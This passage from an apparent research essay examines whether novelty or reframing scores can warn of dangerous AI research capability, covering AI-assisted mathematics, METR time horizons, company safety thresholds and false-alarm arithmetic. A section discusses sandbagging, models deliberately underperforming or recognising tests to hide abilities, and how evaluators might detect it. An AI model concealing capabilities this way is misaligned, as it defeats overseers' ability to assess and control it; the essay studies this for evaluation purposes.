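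The Riemann proof doesn't refute this. Rubinstein checked the proof and found that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so in the strictest sense it is a deduction from established premises. But so are most human proofs, including many that introduced new ways of thinking, which means that very little human mathematics is transformational either if "premises" means axioms. If "premises" instead means the representation in which mathematicians approach a problem, then replacing derivatives with theta lifts is some evidence against the claim, though Alpöge's part in it weakens that evidence.

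The inference that a model of human language "cannot transform" is also doubtful. Franceschelli and Musolesi write that agents remain subject to human limits, but people invented non-Euclidean geometry within those limits. A model can also assign a small probability to a sentence that nobody has written, and with a reliable checker it can discard thousands of failed attempts before finding one that works. Franceschelli and Musolesi make an exception for models whose further training has pushed them away from the human pattern. Developers now train models heavily on whether their answers are correct, so the exception may cover many of the systems behind these results.

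The claim is more plausible if the standard is a new geometry or an equally fundamental change of concepts. The three results answered questions that people had already posed precisely, and none was an attempt to change the axioms of its subject.

### Who deserves the credit

Alpöge wrote that he guided the work to the right situation and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Quanta Magazine says that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed his expertise. But the starting point came partly from AI. Mowshowitz notes that Alpöge's timeline begins with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October, six weeks before the proof was complete.

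OpenAI has signed its recent mathematical papers with the company's name, Anthropic has listed Claude as the author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which says that credit should stay with people. Tim Gowers disagreed in the case of the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May. He wrote that the model used difficult mathematics that people had developed, but that the solution itself had not been credited to a human, "and nor should it be in my view".

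An evaluator doesn't need to decide who the author is. David Holmes, who helped write the declaration, points out that authorship bundles together several roles, such as having the idea, writing the text and taking responsibility for it. For a safety test, the useful question is which decisions a person made:

| Decision | Riemann proof | InnovationEval | Shadow evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to work on | Known problem, chosen by people | Epoch AI | The original researchers |
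| Which approach to take | Alpöge, building partly on an OpenAI result | The model | The agent |
| How to carry it out | Mostly Claude near the end | The model | The agent |
| Whether it worked | Lean, with outside checks | Experiments and Epoch AI's review | The original researchers |

A vague prompt doesn't prove that people contributed little. *How much has discovery accelerated?* warns that human expertise can still shape the result through the choice of problem, the model's training and the checking of answers. It quotes several companies that stress how generic their prompts were, including one in which a non-mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, months before the proof.

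Colton and colleagues' method of removing knowledge offers a way to measure how much the human contributed. An evaluator could take a model whose training ended before October and give it the Riemann problem with increasing amounts of help: first the problem alone, then the suggestion to adapt Stepanov's argument, then the simpler setting from which Alpöge worked. The evaluator would record the first level at which the model proposes something to replace the repeated zeros. Reaching that idea from the problem alone would be much stronger evidence of reframing than reaching it after the last hint. The model would need to write only a proposal, not a complete proof, but someone would have to judge whether a different proposal could also work.

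### How much research needs no reframing

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measured progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model completes tasks of that length with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

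A 27-hour task may consist entirely of routine steps. A task may also be long only because people don't see the short way through it. Someone might work on the domino board for a day before thinking of colours, and then finish in minutes. Success on long tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model reframes problems.

By contrast, models did poorly on METR's tasks that were harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

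Even so, AI is taking over a growing share of research. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that AI led 26 percent of its research and development in August, based on ratings by its own models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the effect on the company's progress. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Readers can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

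Kapoor and Narayanan use Amdahl's law to explain why automating part of the work may not speed up the whole by much. If AI does a fraction $f$ of the work $k$ times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

If AI does half the work of research a hundred times faster, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast. But if reframing takes up 5 percent of researchers' time and AI does everything else a hundred times faster, research goes about 17 times as fast, even though AI does none of the reframing.

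The real fraction is unknown. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. Researchers could add a second rating for how often each task requires a change of representation. Progress depends on new approaches as well as time. If nobody finds any, faster execution may use up the promising work within the old ones.

### Which measure moves with the results

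Time horizons, which measure general ability, rose over the same period as AI's share of research at Anthropic and its successes in mathematics. But any two quantities that rise over a year will correlate, even if they are barely related. And because a time horizon is itself a measure of capability, the correlation can't show a link to autonomous research beyond general capability.

The measures of originality and judgement give weaker evidence. In the shadow evaluations, papers with fairly good originality scores were still rejected. In TASTE, most models were no better than chance at choosing between research proposals that had not yet been carried out. The word tests did not significantly predict scores for scientific ideas after controlling for general ability. None of these results gave reason to expect the proofs of October and November.

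Forecasters missed them too. Mowshowitz reports that the Metaculus forecast for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s as recently as July, and about 2035 just before the announcement. Extending a trend is unreliable here. In the August review of matrix multiplication, fourteen years of tiny improvements did not indicate that the next one was coming.

How easily an answer can be checked explains the pattern better than any novelty score. Lean can reject a faulty proof automatically, so a system can make many attempts and keep only what works. In InnovationEval, each attempt used GPU time and gave a noisy score. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had no automatic way to check whether they had answered the question. This explanation comes after the fact and rests on a handful of cases, but future experiments with withheld discoveries could test it by varying how easy the answers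 are to check while keeping the problems similarly difficult.

Software vulnerabilities are also relatively easy to check, because an attack on a test copy either works or fails. *How much has discovery accelerated?* found that the number of vulnerabilities reported in OpenSSL, software that encrypts much internet traffic, rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. Outside evidence supports crediting AI with 18 of those 39. Heavier spending on the search may account for part of the rise, and a reported flaw is not an attack. But this capability is dangerous and growing quickly, and a system can succeed in this field by searching for familiar kinds of mistake.

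## Deciding when a score should count as a warning

Companies already act when a model becomes good at finding software flaws. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI must use stronger safeguards once a model reaches that threshold. No threshold at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google mentions creativity or reframing, although several mention novelty.

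### How the companies word their thresholds

The current versions are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). All three companies set their thresholds for AI research by how much human work AI can replace or how fast the research progresses.

| Company | Thresholds for AI research | Where "novel" appears in a threshold |
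|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: the model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Biological threats and strategies for cyberattack |
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research | Chemical and biological weapons |
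| Google | AI has sped up progress substantially beyond historical rates, or it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Nowhere |

None of these thresholds comes with a way to measure novelty. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons doesn't need one, because a model meets it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred specialists who could otherwise do the work.

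A model can meet OpenAI's threshold for cyberattack in two ways. It can devise and carry out "novel strategies" against well-defended targets, though OpenAI doesn't state what a strategy must differ from to count as novel. It can also develop zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. Evaluators can check whether an exploit is novel in this sense because it is clear what earlier knowledge to compare it with. OpenAI's description of Astra matches the zero-day part of the threshold.

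The research thresholds are hard to apply even without the word "novel". Anthropic wrote in July that its own threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and that the company can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

### Testing the processes behind creativity

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind divide general intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and problem solving. They considered including creativity but left it out. They argue that judging the quality of something entirely new is highly subjective, and that producing new and good things may simply be a general feature of intelligent behaviour, so creativity may be "difficult to isolate". They would instead test abilities that contribute to it, namely cognitive flexibility (switching between ways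 of thinking and producing a variety of ideas), world knowledge and problem solving. A model's score for each faculty would be the share of a representative sample of adults that it outperforms.

These processes are easier to test, but they may not add up to reframing. A model could switch easily between approaches it learned in training, know a great deal and solve hard problems without producing a representation it had not been given. A problem can also require one half of cognitive flexibility without the other. Someone placing dominoes on the board needs to switch once, to counting colours, and a long list of other ideas would not help.

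Ordinary adults are also the wrong comparison for a safety test. A model might beat 99 percent of them at flexibility and still add nothing to advanced research. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers haven't yet shown how the faculties relate to performance in real work. Their framework also excludes propensities, which they take to include a system's usual problem-solving strategies, so it wouldn't measure how often a model reframes a problem unprompted.

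### Five checks before acting on a score

Before anyone acts on a novelty score, it should pass these checks:

1. It gives trivial baselines low scores. The Divergent Association Task fails, because a short program that picks dissimilar nouns beats language models at it.
2. It adds something to general capability, measured as specificity. The evaluator should use more than one measure of capability.
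3. It predicts an outcome that matters, such as how often a model finds exploits missing from a catalogue, or how much of a withheld discovery's gain it achieves.
4. It moves before that outcome does, and by longer than people need to respond.
5. It holds up when developers train models on it and when models underperform on purpose.

The fourth check needs a series of models over time. Testing thirty models in the same week might reveal a strong correlation between score and outcome, but not which came first. If the score crosses its warning level in March, the harmful behaviour appears in September, and safeguards take four months to build, the warning leaves two months to spare. That margin may not last, because at the rate METR measured, the length of tasks a model can complete roughly triples in half a year. If progress speeds up further, a six-month lead among last year's models could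 shrink to three months.

Developers can run the first half of the fifth check themselves by training a copy of a model on one family of reframing problems, then testing it on other families and on the outcome. If only the score on the practised family rises, then developers can raise the score without changing the ability.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to detect. A model that hides its ability to reframe only has to solve problems conventionally, or fail as an ordinary model would. OpenAI plans to respond to sandbagging either by finding a way to draw out the hidden ability or by assuming a conservative upper limit on it. On the matched trap problems, the success rate with the hint could serve as that limit, unless the model also fails the hinted versions on purpose.

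Another approach is to train a suspect model briefly on a few trap problems and see whether its score jumps. A jump might mean that the training revealed an existing ability or taught the model a new one. Giving the same training to an older model that probably lacks the ability would help distinguish the two. Hidden abilities can also complicate other capability tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but acknowledges that those capabilities may be stronger than the company believes, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

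### How much one flag is worth

Even a fairly accurate test can be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Suppose 5 percent of models have a dangerous capacity for reframing. A test catches 80 percent of these models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, 50 have the capacity and the test flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the other 950. The share of flagged models that have the capacity is therefore

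$$\frac{40}{40 + 95} \approx 0.30$$

In general, if $p$ is the share of all models with the capacity, $s$ the share of those that the test catches, and $f$ the share of the others that it wrongly flags, then

$$P(\text{capacity} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

A second test with the same error rates could change this a lot. The table shows the results when the evaluator requires both tests to flag a model, or only one.

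| Rule | Flagged, with the capacity (of 50) | Flagged, without it (of 950) | Share of flagged models with the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Both tests, if independent | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |
| Either test, if independent | 48 | 180.5 | 21% |
| Both tests, if half the false alarms recur | 32 | 47.5 | 40% |

Requiring both flags makes an alarm much more likely to be correct, but it misses 18 dangerous models instead of 10. Accepting either flag misses only two, but it raises nearly twice as many false alarms.

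The 77 percent assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that once we know whether a model has the capacity, the result of one test doesn't help predict the result of the other. Two sets of puzzles probably don't meet this condition. A model that has memorised many tricks may pass both without being able to reframe anything, and a model that hides its ability may fail both. If both tests use the same AI judge, they also share its mistakes. If half of the first test's false alarms recur on the second, a double flag is right only 40 percent of the time (last row). If all of them recur, the second test adds nothing. A better second test would go wrong for different reasons than the first. For example, a withheld-discovery test could be used alongside the puzzles, although general ability raises scores on both.

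The error rates are also uncertain. If a test wrongly flagged 2 of 20 models, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 32 percent, and the chance that a flagged model has the capacity would range from 77 percent down to 12 percent. Counting false alarms also requires a list of which models have the capacity, and nobody has one for reframing. The 5 percent base rate is an assumption too. A flag would be right 7 percent of the time if 1 percent of models had the capacity and 67 percent of the time if 20 percent had it, so the same score would deserve more alarm when the capacity was more common.

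Whether 30 percent is enough depends on what happens next. If acting costs $c$ and prevents harm $h$ when the model really has the capacity, acting is worthwhile when

$$P(\text{capacity}) > \frac{c}{h}$$

At 30 percent, the harm prevented must be at least 3.4 times the cost of acting. Another week of testing might easily meet that standard, but halting a large training run might not.

A model that the test doesn't flag still has a 1.2 percent chance (10 out of 865) of having the capacity. If the possible harm is so great that even 1.2 percent justifies acting, the developer should act whatever the test shows. The score can change a decision only when $c/h$ lies between 1.2 and 30 percent.

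### A threshold, a prompt or a record

A company could use a novelty score in three ways, each with a counterpart in the existing frameworks:

| Use | Existing counterpart | Checks the score should pass first | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold that triggers action | OpenAI's Critical thresholds | All five | Delayed research or release |
| A prompt for closer testing | Google's alert thresholds | The first two, and some evidence for the third | Days or weeks of extra testing |
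| A record kept for research | OpenAI's Research Categories | The first | Very little |

A company that uses the score as a threshold must be prepared to stop work because of it. When a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August, after a security incident and early evidence that Astra might be Critical, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Further tests confirmed the early evidence about Astra, but those tests measured the dangerous skill itself. A company using a reframing score this way would have to accept similar delays because of results on puzzles that nobody has shown to be connected to harm.

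The score needs less evidence behind it if it only prompts closer testing. In 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without help into a "checkpoint", which would lead to more evaluation but not automatically trigger stricter safeguards. Google sets alert thresholds to give notice that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment, which is the fourth check in practice. When a model crosses one, Google examines how close it is to the critical level, and may move the alert threshold if the model is still far away. This makes sense when the alert came too early, but a company that moves the threshold after every alert will eventually have no warning, so it should record its reasons each time.

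The score should also be used only to add tests. In the example above, the test missed 10 of the 50 dangerous models, so a low score is no reason to skip other tests.

Keeping a record is the easiest use to justify now. OpenAI gives a capability its full attention only if evaluations can "closely track" the potential for severe harm, and no reframing score does that yet. Its Research Categories cover capabilities that don't meet all its criteria but still deserve study. A useful record would include the problems, the full answers and the exact version of each model, so researchers could later check whether the scores predicted what those models and their successors did. This work could also make stricter uses of the scores possible. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities, calls for more precise and repeatable measurement of AI risks,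 partly to reduce the need for large safety margins.

### Measuring the outcome directly

A company worried about automated research could measure how much research AI is doing instead of using a novelty score. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. But that figure measures effort, so a hundred agents repeating the same failed experiment would raise it.

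The pace of progress is closer to what matters. Anthropic's threshold requires two years of usual progress in one. In its example, if computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the pace would make it 81-fold. Google may also use its own progress as evidence, because it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does.

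Measuring research progress directly removes the need to show that puzzle scores predict it, and also counts advances made without any reframing. Someone still has to decide how much of the progress is due to AI. Anthropic decided in July that a constant rate of progress would not meet its threshold, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI tools. The threshold is meant to capture the start of rapid self-improvement.

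The main objection to relying on outcomes is that they arrive late. The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that a company moving at five times the normal pace could make about three years' worth of progress before "several months" had passed. The post also objects that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement. It recommends halting when METR's time horizon passes two months, as measured by an independent body. That would give earlier notice, but a time horizon measures general capability. A reframing score would therefore have to improve on an existing early signal.

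How much the delay matters depends on the danger. Faster research is not itself a catastrophe, so a company that notices the acceleration quickly may still have time to respond. With a new biological weapon, a warning that relies on measuring the outcome would come only after the harm it was meant to prevent.

A company can also act on the outcome it expects. Anthropic's threshold allows for this, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It cited its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not its current models' performance or a novelty score. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

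Evaluators can use such forecasts to test whether a reframing score adds predictive information. They could ask one group of forecasters to predict next year's pace of research from capability scores and past progress, and ask a second group to do the same with the reframing scores as well. The score would be worth acting on only if the second group's forecasts were more accurate.
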